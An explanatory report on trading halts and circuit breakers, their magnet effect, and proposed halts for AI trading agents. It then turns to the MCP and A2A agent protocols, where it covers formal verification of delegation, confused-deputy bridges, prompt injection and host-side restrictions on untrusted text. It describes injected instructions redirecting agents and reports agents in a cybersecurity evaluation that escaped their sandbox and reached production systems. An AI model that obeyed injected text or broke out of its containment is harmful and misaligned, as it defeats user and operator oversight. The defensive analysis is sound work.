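If a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes, nobody can sell them for less than $47.50. But the band moves with the price, so it limits how fast the price can fall, not how far. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute is always about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the bottom of the band, even though it loses 26% in half an hour.

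Korea also has a fixed daily limit, which stops any share from trading more than 30% above or below its previous close. This works like the $1,000 cap on book prices. It guarantees that no sale takes place below the lower limit, but not that an owner who wants to sell will find a buyer.

### What a market-wide halt guarantees

Once a halt begins, no trades take place on the exchanges it covers until the set time has passed. This is true regardless of how many traders want to sell, what programs they use or how many accounts each of them has. The guarantee depends on the index being calculated correctly, the signal reaching every exchange and each matching engine stopping trades when it receives the signal.

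A halt doesn't put a floor under the price. Suppose a share closed at $100 yesterday and was trading at $93 when the market halted. During the halt, traders submit these orders:

- Buyers want 1,000 shares at up to $92, another 2,000 at up to $89 and another 4,000 at up to $86.
- Sellers offer 5,000 shares at any price, another 1,000 at $88 or more and another 2,000 at $91 or more.

The exchange reopens with an auction at the price where the most shares change hands.

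| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $92 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| $89 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| $86 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The share reopens at $86 without trading at any price between $93 and $86. An investor who had told an agent to sell 1,000 shares if the price fell to $90 would receive $86,000, not $90,000. If every share reopened this way, the index would be down 14%, past the second threshold, and the market would immediately halt again.

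The halt may still have helped. If the buyers at $86 arrived only during the 15 minutes, without the halt sellers would have offered 5,000 shares to buyers who wanted only 3,000, and the last 2,000 would have had no buyer at any price. The main argument for halts is that they give buyers time to notice a low price and find out whether there is a good reason for it.

A halt also can't stop trading in places it doesn't cover. In the 1990s, Nikkei share-index futures traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and Osaka had the stricter price limits. Berkman and Steenbeek found in 1998 that trading moved to Singapore when prices neared Osaka's limit.

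### Why traders may sell before a halt

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and their selling can trigger it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen and his co-authors built a model in which the effect occurs even though the market has no other flaws.

The model has two kinds of investors, who disagree about how much a share will eventually pay. Without a halt, the price is an average of their valuations, weighted by wealth. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell some shares and repay part of the loan whenever the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, so a large enough fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore borrow less as a halt becomes more likely.

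In a simplified example, yesterday's close was $100 and the market halts if the price falls to $93. After some bad news, the optimists think the share is worth $98 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. Each group has half the wealth, so without a halt the price would be about $94. But that is close to the halt, so the optimists start selling to repay their loans. The pessimists have to buy these shares, which gives their valuation more weight in the price. If that weight rises to three-quarters, the price falls to 0.25 × 98 + 0.75 × 90 = $92, and the market halts. Without the halt rule, the same news would not have pushed the price below $93.

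Once the market closes, the optimists can't hold shares with borrowed money. The price then depends only on the pessimists, however few they are, and falls to $90. The effect on volatility is therefore larger when pessimists are a small minority. If they had only a tenth of the wealth, the price without a halt would be $97.20, so a halt would lower it by $7.20 instead of $4.

The effect on the chance of a halt is negligible when the price is far above the threshold and grows as the price falls toward it. The effect disappears just above the threshold, where the price would almost certainly have crossed anyway. A stricter threshold makes very large daily price swings less likely but medium-sized ones more likely.

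Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who chooses a halt threshold using price records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the rule will stop trading, and may set the threshold at too small a price fall. Those records come from a time when nobody was selling to get out before a halt.

The model exaggerates how long a halt lasts. Its market stays closed until the end of the trading period, whereas a first-level halt in the US lasts 15 minutes. Investors have less reason to fear a short halt.

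### When halts make investors better off

In the 2017 draft, halts make investors worse off because they prevent useful trades. For example, a pension fund that needs cash may want to sell to an investor who is happy to take on more risk. The trade would benefit both, but they can't make it while the market is closed.

The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that halts can also make investors better off. Whether they do depends on how much people trade to share risk and how much out of irrational speculation, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). When two investors bet against each other because each is wrongly certain about the future, they take on risk and gain nothing on average, so a halt can protect them by preventing such bets.

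An exchange can't tell these trades apart. An order contains a price and a quantity, and the pension fund's order may look exactly like the gambler's.

### China in January 2016

After severe price swings in 2015, China introduced a market-wide trading halt based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

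The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. The index was down 5% by 13:12, which halted trading until 13:27. Seven minutes later it was down 7%, and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt began at 9:42. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day about two minutes later, half an hour after the market had opened. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

The thresholds were so close together that a further fall of 2.1% after the first halt, from 95 to 93, would close the market. Anyone who still needed to sell that day had to do it right after the reopening, along with everyone else in the same position. In the US, the index has to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second threshold.

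Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market. They find that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation.

The rule can't explain the whole slide, though. Factory data were weak that week, the yuan was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices also kept falling after the regulator suspended the rule, and the CSI 300 ended January about a fifth lower than it started. The halts more plausibly explain why the last two percentage points of the fall took only seven minutes on Monday and two minutes on Thursday.

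### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

The magnet effect is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6% is usually in trouble already. Fast falls and heavy trading near a threshold don't prove that the threshold caused them, so researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

Several studies support the effect. Chen and colleagues report that market data fit their model's predictions, which include a sharp rise in volatility and a burst of trading as a halt approaches. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that rose to their individual price ceilings while the wider market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was 3% from a market-wide halt. Few shares rose this way, so the exact figure may be unreliable. Cho and colleagues found in 2003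 that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached their daily ceilings, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster as they approached their floors.

The first US halt also fits the pattern. On 27 October 1997, the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or just 4.54%, which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached the next threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early. Prices stabilised the next day. Regulators later replaced the point thresholds with much wider percentage ones.

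Other studies found no magnet effect. Berkman and Steenbeek compared Osaka's futures with nearly identical ones in Singapore to better estimate what the price would have been without Osaka's stricter limit. They saw no sign that the limit attracted the price. Abad and Pascual found in 2007 that limits didn't attract prices in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction of about five minutes.

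In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A working group of market participants, including the exchanges that run these halts, concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The index never reached the second threshold, although it came within about a percentage point on 16 March. But on three of the four days, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Hui Chen has questioned whether trading needed to stop so often during a major economic shock, according to MIT Sloan.

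The March 2020 halts provide little evidence about the magnet effect, because three of the four began within five minutes of the opening. Most of the bad news had arrived overnight, so traders had almost no time to react to an approaching threshold. Only the 18 March halt came after a long approach to the threshold, and one case is not enough to show whether the effect exists.

The studies may disagree partly because the rules differ. The magnet effect should be strongest when traders expect to be unable to trade for a long time. China's second threshold closed the market for the rest of the day, whereas a Spanish auction was over in minutes. This explanation fits the model, but it doesn't account for Taiwan, where the limits didn't stop trading at all.

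### Ten halts in Korea in 2026

The halt on 6 November 2026 was the Korean exchange's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The last seven each followed a fall of at least 8% in the KOSPI, the main share index, and the first three did too if those seven are typical. The table lists the last seven, using CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026), Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026) and other Korea Times articles.

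| Date | Count | Halt began | Reported cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Not given | Just after opening | Fall in US chip shares; strong US jobs report | The Korea Times |
| 26 June | Fifth | 12:10 | Profit-taking in large technology shares | The Korea Times |
| 7 July | Sixth | 13:51 | Doubts that record AI-related earnings would last | CNA |
| 13 July | Seventh | 13:28 | US and Iranian strikes | The Korea Times |
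| 29 July | Eighth | 12:31 | Doubts about technology companies' AI spending | The Korea Times |
| 15 October | Not given | Not given | Not given | Xinhua |
| 6 November | Tenth | 9:03 | Fall in US technology shares after the midterm elections | The Korea Times |

The count is consistent, since exactly one halt must have occurred between the eighth and tenth halts, and the one on 15 October fits. The KOSDAQ, an index of mostly smaller companies, also fell by more than 8% that day.

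None of the reported causes is trading by AI agents. Several of these reports do mention AI, but as something investors were valuing. On 6 November, for instance, investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of AI data centres. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

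Each halt worked as the rule requires. But stopping the market for 20 minutes doesn't prevent another 8% fall a few days later. There were ten halts in a year, and the seventh came six days after the sixth.

With this many cases, researchers could test for a magnet effect more directly by checking whether the KOSPI, once down 7%, was more likely to reach 8% than markets with similar falls but no threshold at 8%. The halts on 8 June and 6 November would help little, for the same reason as most of those in March 2020. On 6 November, the index must have been down 8% within two minutes of the opening, because it had to stay there for a minute before the halt at 9:03.

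### Halting on volatility instead of price

A price threshold treats a slow fall and a sudden one alike. An exchange could instead stop trading when prices move too violently. One measure is *realised volatility*, the square root of the sum of squared price changes over a period. Suppose an exchange adds up one-minute changes over the last five hours and halts at 2%:

| Price movement | Net change | Realised volatility | Halt? |
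|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 7% evenly over five hours | −7% | 0.4% | No |
| Falls 7% evenly over five minutes | −7% | 3.1% | Yes |
| Alternates between +1% and −1% for six minutes | About 0% | 2.4% | Yes |

This rule allows trading to continue during an orderly fall, which makes sense if the price is falling for a good reason. It halts trading during the five-minute crash, when a pause is most likely to help. But it also halts the third market, where the price shows no net change. In a thinly traded market, somebody could cause that halt on purpose by pushing the price up and down.

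A volatility trigger also removes the fixed price that traders can see approaching. It may not remove the magnet effect, because traders still have a reason to sell before trading stops. Their rush to sell would raise the volatility that the trigger measures. Traders could also see how close the halt was by using a program that calculates the exchange's formula every second.

Some exchanges combine the two approaches. Korea's exchange, for example, moves a single stock into a two-minute auction if its price jumps too far from recent trades. This is usually called a volatility interruption, but it works more like a price band because the size of the jump triggers it.

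Frequent batch auctions address a different problem, the reward for being slightly faster than everyone else. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news breaks, a trader who reacts in one millisecond always beats one who takes two. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges should instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price. The faster trader gets into an earlier auction only if an interval ends between the two orders, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise both orders enter the same auction and the better price wins. Trading never stops, so traders have no reason to rush to trade before a halt, but the price can still collapse from one auction to the next if everybody wants to sell.

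### Proposals for AI traders

Regulators worry that many AI agents will do the same thing at once. Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if they have drifted from their original objectives. Michael Selig, who chairs the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), made a similar point at a forum on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he said agents built on comparable models might trade in correlated ways, and that their speed could make markets harder to monitor.

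Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he mentioned herding as a possible future risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, and collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them.

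The proposals are at an early stage. Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public-policy goals into agents' objectives. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

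The CFTC is further from a specific rule. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agenda for the agency's October forum proposed no policy change. However, WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice. Selig pointed out that the current framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its role. Agents make this harder. His example was a refrigerator that earns money from cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries.

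A market-wide halt avoids that problem because it stops everyone. To use a kill switch that stops only AI agents, an exchange would need to know which orders come from them. India's tags for algorithmic orders wouldn't be enough, since orders from simple scripts are tagged too. Stopping only the agents could also make a crash worse. If agents had placed buy orders for 6,000 of the 7,000 shares sought in the reopening auction above, switching them off would leave everyone else with buyers for only 1,000 shares.

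Korea's exchange uses a milder selective halt. When share-index futures move sharply, it suspends *program trading* (mainly large baskets of shares bought or sold together) for five minutes while other trading continues.

### What carries over from stock markets

During a halt, an exchange can refuse an AI agent's order as easily as a person's. John Lothian News reports that participants in a CFTC discussion proposed *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that code is correct, for systems used in trading by agents. This would suit a halt well because the required behaviour is easy to state exactly. Engineers could prove that the software always refuses orders during a halt, but not that the price will be stable when trading resumes.

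The benefits of a pause are less certain to carry over to AI agents. Fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news, talk to colleagues and change their minds. But a hundred copies of one model that see the same data before and after the pause will probably send the same orders when it ends. The pause helps only if it brings in new information, new buyers or the agents' principals. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does, but a platform could ask each principal to confirm, once per halt, that its agent should resume trading. The halt would then have to be long enough for people to respond, and a long halt gives agents more reason to sell before it begins.

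The magnet effect could be stronger or weaker among AI agents. In Chen and colleagues' model, it depends on investors who see a halt coming and understand what they would lose. A program can continuously track how close the price is to the threshold, which few individual investors do. But an agent whose instructions don't mention halts might ignore them, and a learning agent would seldom experience one, even in Korea in 2026. The central banks could test this in their simulations by running the same agents with and without a halt rule and counting how often the price reaches the threshold. Counting only in a market without halts would miss the rule's effect on how agents trade.

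Designers can also learn from China's thresholds. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered halts for networks of agents. If a complete shutdown closely follows a mild first tier, agents that notice the first tier have a strong reason to finish what they are doing before the shutdown. Wider gaps between the tiers, or a second halt that is also short, would weaken this incentive.

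Stock-market halts also depend on conditions that many agent markets lack. The S&P 500 has a closing price every day, whereas a market for computing time may never close and may have no index. Its operator would have to choose a moving reference price, and a slow enough fall would never reach the threshold, which is also a weakness of price bands. US stock exchanges halt together, but agents blocked on one platform could continue on another.

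A halt can do more damage when agents are in the middle of a task. A share trade is complete once buyer and seller are matched, but a halt might prevent an agent from booking a hotel after it has bought a non-refundable flight. To avoid this, a platform could refuse new tasks but let agents finish the ones they have started. Agents that expected a halt could then start as many tasks as possible beforehand, so the platform would also need to limit how much each unfinished task could still spend.

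## Communication protocols between agents and tools

An agent that books a flight must send requests to other companies' software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools such as calendars, databases and payment systems. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent give a task to another. Both protocols are written rules for messages, so researchers can translate them into mathematics and have a computer check them.

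### Who talks to whom

In MCP, a *server* offers tools, and the *host* is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. The language model never contacts a server directly. It requests a tool, and the host decides whether to pass the request on, which makes the host an enforcement point. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, note that the user's approval at this point is often the only defence. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

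In A2A, an agent publishes an *Agent Card* that lists its skills. Another agent can then send it a task, exchange messages about the task and receive the result. The sender doesn't see how the other agent works, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A doesn't describe which tools that agent uses. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

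### What a message can authorise

An MCP request names the tool to be called. Since July 2026, requests sent over the web also carry this name in a header, which a gateway can check without reading the message body. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate requires servers to reject a request if its header and body do not match. A company can therefore use a gateway to stop its agents from calling a tool named "delete_file", however the agents behave.

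An agent that receives an A2A message has to work out what the sender wants from ordinary text, such as "Restart payments-api in production", because the message doesn't name an operation. If the agent lacks the authority to act on the message, it can pause the task and ask for authorisation. The authorisation request passes up the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide.

The A2A protocol doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). An agent also can't assume that approval for one step extends to later messages in the same task.

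AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, suggests that senders also declare the operation in machine-readable form. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions. Otherwise, an agent could gain a permission just by claiming it.

### Checking every reachable state

A *model checker* is a program that tests a rule against every state a system can reach. Engineers describe the system's starting state and the steps that can change it. The program tries every step from the start, then every step from each resulting state, and continues until it finds no new states. If a state breaks the rule, the program prints the steps that led there, called a *counterexample*. A rule that holds in every reachable state, as the $1,000 price cap on books did, is an *invariant*.

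The description usually includes an attacker. In the standard version, which Dolev and Yao published in 1983, the attacker controls the network and can read, change, replay and forge messages, but can't break encryption or sign with someone else's key. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adds three abilities that matter for language models. Its attacker can hide instructions in text that a model reads, exaggerate what an agent or tool is authorised to do, and pass on permissions more widely than the original grant allowed.

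The models are written in TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport designed for describing systems. A program called TLC then searches the models' possible states.

### A delegate never holds more than its delegator

Suppose agent A holds two permissions for a task, to read a calendar and to make payments. It can delegate to agent B, which can delegate to agent C. Let *H*(*x*) be the set of permissions that agent *x* holds for this task. The invariant is that whenever *x* has delegated to *y*,

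*H*(*y*) ⊆ *H*(*x*).

In other words, *y* holds nothing that *x* doesn't. Here it is over three steps:

| Step | A holds | B holds | C holds | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | read, pay | nothing | nothing | Yes |
| 1. A gives B "read" | read, pay | read | nothing | Yes |
| 2. B gives C "read" | read, pay | read | read | Yes |
| 3. B gives C "pay" | read, pay | read | read, pay | No |

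Software that checks every delegation can block step 3 by rejecting any permission that the giver doesn't hold. Each permission has then stayed with A, reached only B, or reached both B and C. Two permissions therefore give 3 × 3 = 9 reachable states, and the rule holds in all of them. Without the check, B and C could each hold any of four sets of permissions, which gives 16 states, seven of which break the rule.

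For longer chains, we can prove the rule instead of listing states. The rule holds at the start, when only A has permissions. Each later delegation gives an agent only what its delegator already holds. A delegation also can't break the rule further down the chain, because giving an agent more permissions never makes its delegates' permissions exceed its own.

Taking permissions away is harder. If A withdraws "read" from B after step 2, C still has it, so the software must withdraw it from C as well. The proof also assumes that each agent has only one delegator per task. If A let C make payments directly, C would have a permission that B lacks, even though no agent had broken a rule.

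The rule in *AgentRFC* compares the permissions an agent delegates with its "original" permissions. If "original" means the permissions the agent started with, even step 2 breaks the rule, because B had none of its own. Designers have to decide whether to ban re-delegation or only limit it, and the formulas for the two options look very similar.

### Two safe protocols and an unsafe bridge

Now suppose A may only read the calendar and delegates that task to B under the rule above. B carries out tasks by calling tools on a server, which accepts a call only if B's account has the necessary permission. B works for many customers, so its account can both read calendars and make payments. B then makes a payment while working on A's task.

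| Check | Permission used | Permissions available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates to B | read | A: read | Pass |
| B calls the tool server | pay | B's account: read, pay | Pass |
| A's task reaches the tool server | pay | A: read | Fail |

Each protocol's rule still holds, but a task from an agent that can't pay has led to a payment. B is the *bridge* between the protocols, and it has lost track of whose authority it is using. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. B may have misunderstood the task or followed an instruction in something it read.

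The remedy is to send the task's permissions with each tool call and allow only what appears in both sets. Here, {read} ∩ {read, pay} = {read}, so the server would refuse the payment. But A2A has no standard way to express a task's permissions. AGNTCY sketches a signed object that would express them, but its own software doesn't issue it yet.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses a related problem by forbidding servers from forwarding an access token unchanged to another service, which might trust it by mistake. That rule wouldn't help here, because B used its own valid account.

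### From specification text to real software

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, built a system called AgentThread to look for such failures in five protocols. It works in five steps:

1. The researchers collect each protocol's documents, data formats and software by hand.
2. Software extracts the requirements, with some machine assistance. It records who each one applies to, whether it is a "must", a "should" or a "may", and the passage it comes from. A validator rejects any record whose passage isn't in the document.
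3. A compiler turns the accepted records into TLA+. If a passage has two possible readings, the model includes both.
4. TLC searches for counterexamples of up to 12 operations.
5. Hand-written adapters turn the steps of a counterexample into calls to the real software, to see whether it misbehaves in the same way.

The fifth step matters because a counterexample might only reveal a mistake in the model. For example, one check on MCP sessions failed in the model, but the web software underneath MCP made up for the gap.

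AgentThread applied whichever of 11 checks were relevant to each protocol. Besides MCP and A2A, the study covered the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which had merged into A2A in August 2025, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

| Protocol | Relevant checks | Specification findings | Implementation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
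| MCP | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| A2A | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| ANP | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| ACP | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| Combinations | – | – | 9 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Some of the 80 tests run the software, while others inspect its code to confirm that a safeguard is missing, so 80 is not the number of successful attacks. Zheng and colleagues count 12 of the 35 findings as confirmed by tests, although their results for the individual protocols add up to 20.

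A counterexample is firm evidence that the model allows a failure, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety. The models contain only a few agents, sessions and tools, so the search would miss any failure that needs more of them. Proofs without these limits still depend on assumptions. For example, *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) verifies a small agent protocol with machine-checked proofs, but assumes that faulty agents only crash or lose messages and never lie.

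### Broken requirements and duties nobody owns

Zheng and colleagues sort their findings by what the documents require, which helps to determine who should fix each one.

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Broken requirement | MCP servers must sanitise what their tools return, but the official software kit passed five test instructions through unchanged |
| Ignored recommendation | MCP recommended limiting how long credentials last, but a credential could still work after its session closed |
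| Missing rule | A2A doesn't limit what an agent may re-delegate |
| Duty nobody owns | No protocol stops text from one tool server from triggering an action through another |

An implementation violates a standard only if it breaks a "must" requirement. Someone can report that violation to the maintainers as a bug, whereas a missing rule calls for a change to the specification. When nobody is responsible for a duty, it isn't clear whom to contact. This can happen when one tool server returns a page correctly, a second carries out a valid request, and the host only connects them.

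The researchers also recorded who was responsible for each safeguard in four of the protocols. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, the specification made someone responsible but the software kit provided no way to enforce the duty. Only one security safeguard, ANP's identity check, had both an owner and working enforcement. That check verifies who sent a message, but not whether its contents are safe.

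AgentThread's results describe MCP's November 2025 specification and a version of A2A from before its 1.0 release. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so a credential can no longer outlive one. Servers may instead give an agent an identifier for something it is using, such as a shopping basket. The current MCP specification advises servers to check the caller's authority each time, because such an identifier "is a name, not a capability". The old problem can return if a server skips this check.

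### How to read the 30 composition failures

AgentThread also modelled eight pairings of protocols, including some of a protocol with itself. It tested 43 rules about what should happen at the boundary and found counterexamples to 30. In one counterexample, text from an MCP tool influences a bridge, which then gives an A2A agent more authority than its original grant allowed. Neither protocol keeps a complete record of this, because the bridge is outside both.

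Zheng and colleagues say that these failures appear only when protocols are combined. This is partly true by definition, since a rule about a boundary can't fail where there is no boundary. In the example, though, A2A's limit on delegation had already failed when the researchers checked A2A alone. The calendar example above is a clearer case of failure through combination, because both protocols' own rules hold throughout. AgentThread's results support the claim that few rules govern the boundaries more strongly than they support the claim that 30 sound combinations break.

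The researchers also tested only two of the eight pairings on real software. One was a chain of two MCP servers, and the other joined MCP to the Agent Client Protocol. The other six had no production bridge to test.

*AgentRFC* appeared in March 2026, three months before AgentThread, and used much the same method.

| | *AgentRFC* | AgentThread |
|---|---|---|
| Specification findings | 33 | 35 |
| Implementation tests | 42 | 80 |
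| Pairings modelled | 5 | 8 |
| Boundary rules with counterexamples | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

AgentThread reports 20 failures in the five pairings that both studies cover, the same number as the earlier study. The failure rate is 70% instead of 95% because AgentThread tests 29 rules there instead of 21. Its longer list includes rules that check whether a bridge avoids basic mistakes, such as inventing a login. Both percentages depend on which rules the researchers chose, so neither measures how dangerous the combinations are.

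AgentThread is not an independent replication, since its first two authors also wrote *AgentRFC*. Even so, the two papers disagree about ANP. *AgentRFC* describes it as a white paper for negotiation with the least mature specification of the group, while AgentThread credits it with the strongest built-in security. They also expand the abbreviation differently, so they may have analysed different documents. Even a flawless model check can give a wrong result about a protocol if the model is based on the wrong text.

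### Checking messages as they pass

A model checker examines a protocol before anyone uses it, whereas Albayaydh and Zhao put a proxy between two negotiating agents to check each message as it is sent. If a message breaks a fixed rule, for example by revealing a sealed bid too early or skipping a turn, the proxy returns it to the sender. If an offer is allowed but looks like a mistake, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous offer, the proxy flags it and forwards it.

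They tested this with two agents dividing 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. The first agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good earns 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly earns 300. For each set of 30 negotiations, the table shows the average points as a share of 400, with the standard deviation in brackets, excluding the few negotiations that failed to reach a deal.

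| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (10) | 76% (15) | 78% (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% (9) | 84% (7) | 83% (6) |

With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal, with or without the proxy. The proxy mainly made the smaller model's results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for Llama 4 Scout, but the difference is about one percentage point and could easily be chance with so few trials.

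Unlike AgentThread, the proxy checks the actual messages, in conversations of any length, and can block one that breaks a rule before it arrives. It guarantees that every rule it can check is followed, provided every message passes through it. However, it can't show that the rules are good enough. If they allow a harmful sequence of valid messages, the proxy forwards every one. A designer could use a model checker to find such sequences first and then add rules to block them.

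The proxy also misses manipulation that stays within the format. An offer can have the right turn number and shares that add up correctly, and come with a misleading argument for accepting it. (The false message about a cancelled commitment would have passed too.)

### Why text is the hard part

In most software, data and commands are separate. A calendar program displays the words "delete everything" in an event title without deleting anything. But a language model receives its user's request and the event title as text in the same context, and may follow either. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog acknowledges that models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has put in a web page or an email. Engineers call this attack *prompt injection*.

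MCP's requirement to sanitise tool outputs is therefore difficult to meet. Software can remove forbidden characters, but whether "please forward this to accounts" is an instruction or part of a letter depends on who wrote it and why. A tool that removed every imperative sentence would also remove the steps from recipes and repair manuals. AgentThread was right that the software kit didn't sanitise anything, but no simple filter would fully satisfy the requirement.

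AgentThread can model prompt injection by assuming it succeeds. It adds a step in which untrusted text changes what the agent does next, without predicting which words would do this. The checker can then show what a misled agent could reach. It can't estimate how often a particular AI model would be misled, but that estimate is unnecessary if the rules prevent a misled agent from doing anything harmful.

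The danger also depends on which tools an agent has at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A tool that searches emails may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another, so nobody can certify it as safe by examining it alone.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

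A host can assume that the model will obey any text it reads, and restrict what happens next. For data theft, it needs to remember two facts about the session:

| What the session has read | Can it send data out? |
|---|---|
| Neither private data nor untrusted text | Yes |
| Private data only | Yes |
| Untrusted text only | Yes |
| Both | Only if the user approves |

The host never clears either fact during a session. Once the session has read both, no message can leave without the user's approval, whatever the text says and however the model interprets it. This guarantee holds as long as the host labels sources correctly and controls every outgoing channel. It covers only data theft. Untrusted text could still lead the agent to delete a file, so deletion needs its own rule.

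MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, which would help a host apply rules of interaction. But a server can falsely label its tools, so under the specification, clients should not trust the labels unless they trust the server. If a tool has no labels, clients should assume it may be destructive and may bring in outside content. When a host needs a firm guarantee, the MCP project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which isolates the program.

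The restriction makes an assistant less useful because much of its job is to read strangers' emails alongside the user's private calendar. The assistant would need approval for every reply, and a user who approves everything without looking has no protection. According to the MCP project, developers of autonomous agents see such confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP tools, and about 17% of users switch it on.

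Some restrictions are less of a burden. If the user has already chosen who will receive an email, ordinary code can fill in the address, and nothing the model reads later can change it. Payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases. Under the delegation rule, an agent whose task carries only permission to read a calendar can't make a payment, even if it obeys a malicious instruction.

The restrictions must also carry over when one agent passes information to another. If an agent reads an untrusted page and sends a summary to another agent over A2A without a warning that the source is untrusted, the second agent's host will treat the summary as safe. A host can accept a warning from anyone, since it only adds restrictions. But it shouldn't accept a stranger's assurance that a text is safe, so it has to treat everything from other people's agents as untrusted by default.

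All of this relies on software the agent can't bypass. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents trying to solve a benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their sandbox and reached Hugging Face's production systems. AGNTCY attributes this to the agents having authority beyond their task. Narrower permissions would have helped wherever a working system checked them, but these agents escaped through a flaw in their containment.

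## Marketplaces where agents trade for people

The failures at the bridge between MCP and A2A arose because nobody controlled both sides. A marketplace has one operator that sets the rules for listings, offers, payments and disputes, so the operator can make those rules work together. It can give traders several unconditional guarantees, but trials with real people show that these guarantees leave out much of what traders care about.

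### What a platform can enforce for any agent

Suppose one agent is selling a concert ticket for $65 and another wants to buy it. If they trade directly, one has to hand over the ticket or the money first, and the other could then keep both. Splitting the exchange into a hundred small instalments would reduce this risk but not remove it, because whoever owes the last instalment can keep it.

If a platform records who owns each ticket and how much money each trader has, it can change both records in one step. Either the ticket goes to the buyer and the $65 goes to the seller, or nothing happens. Programmers call this an *atomic* transaction. Neither agent can end up with both the ticket and the money, even if it tries to cheat.

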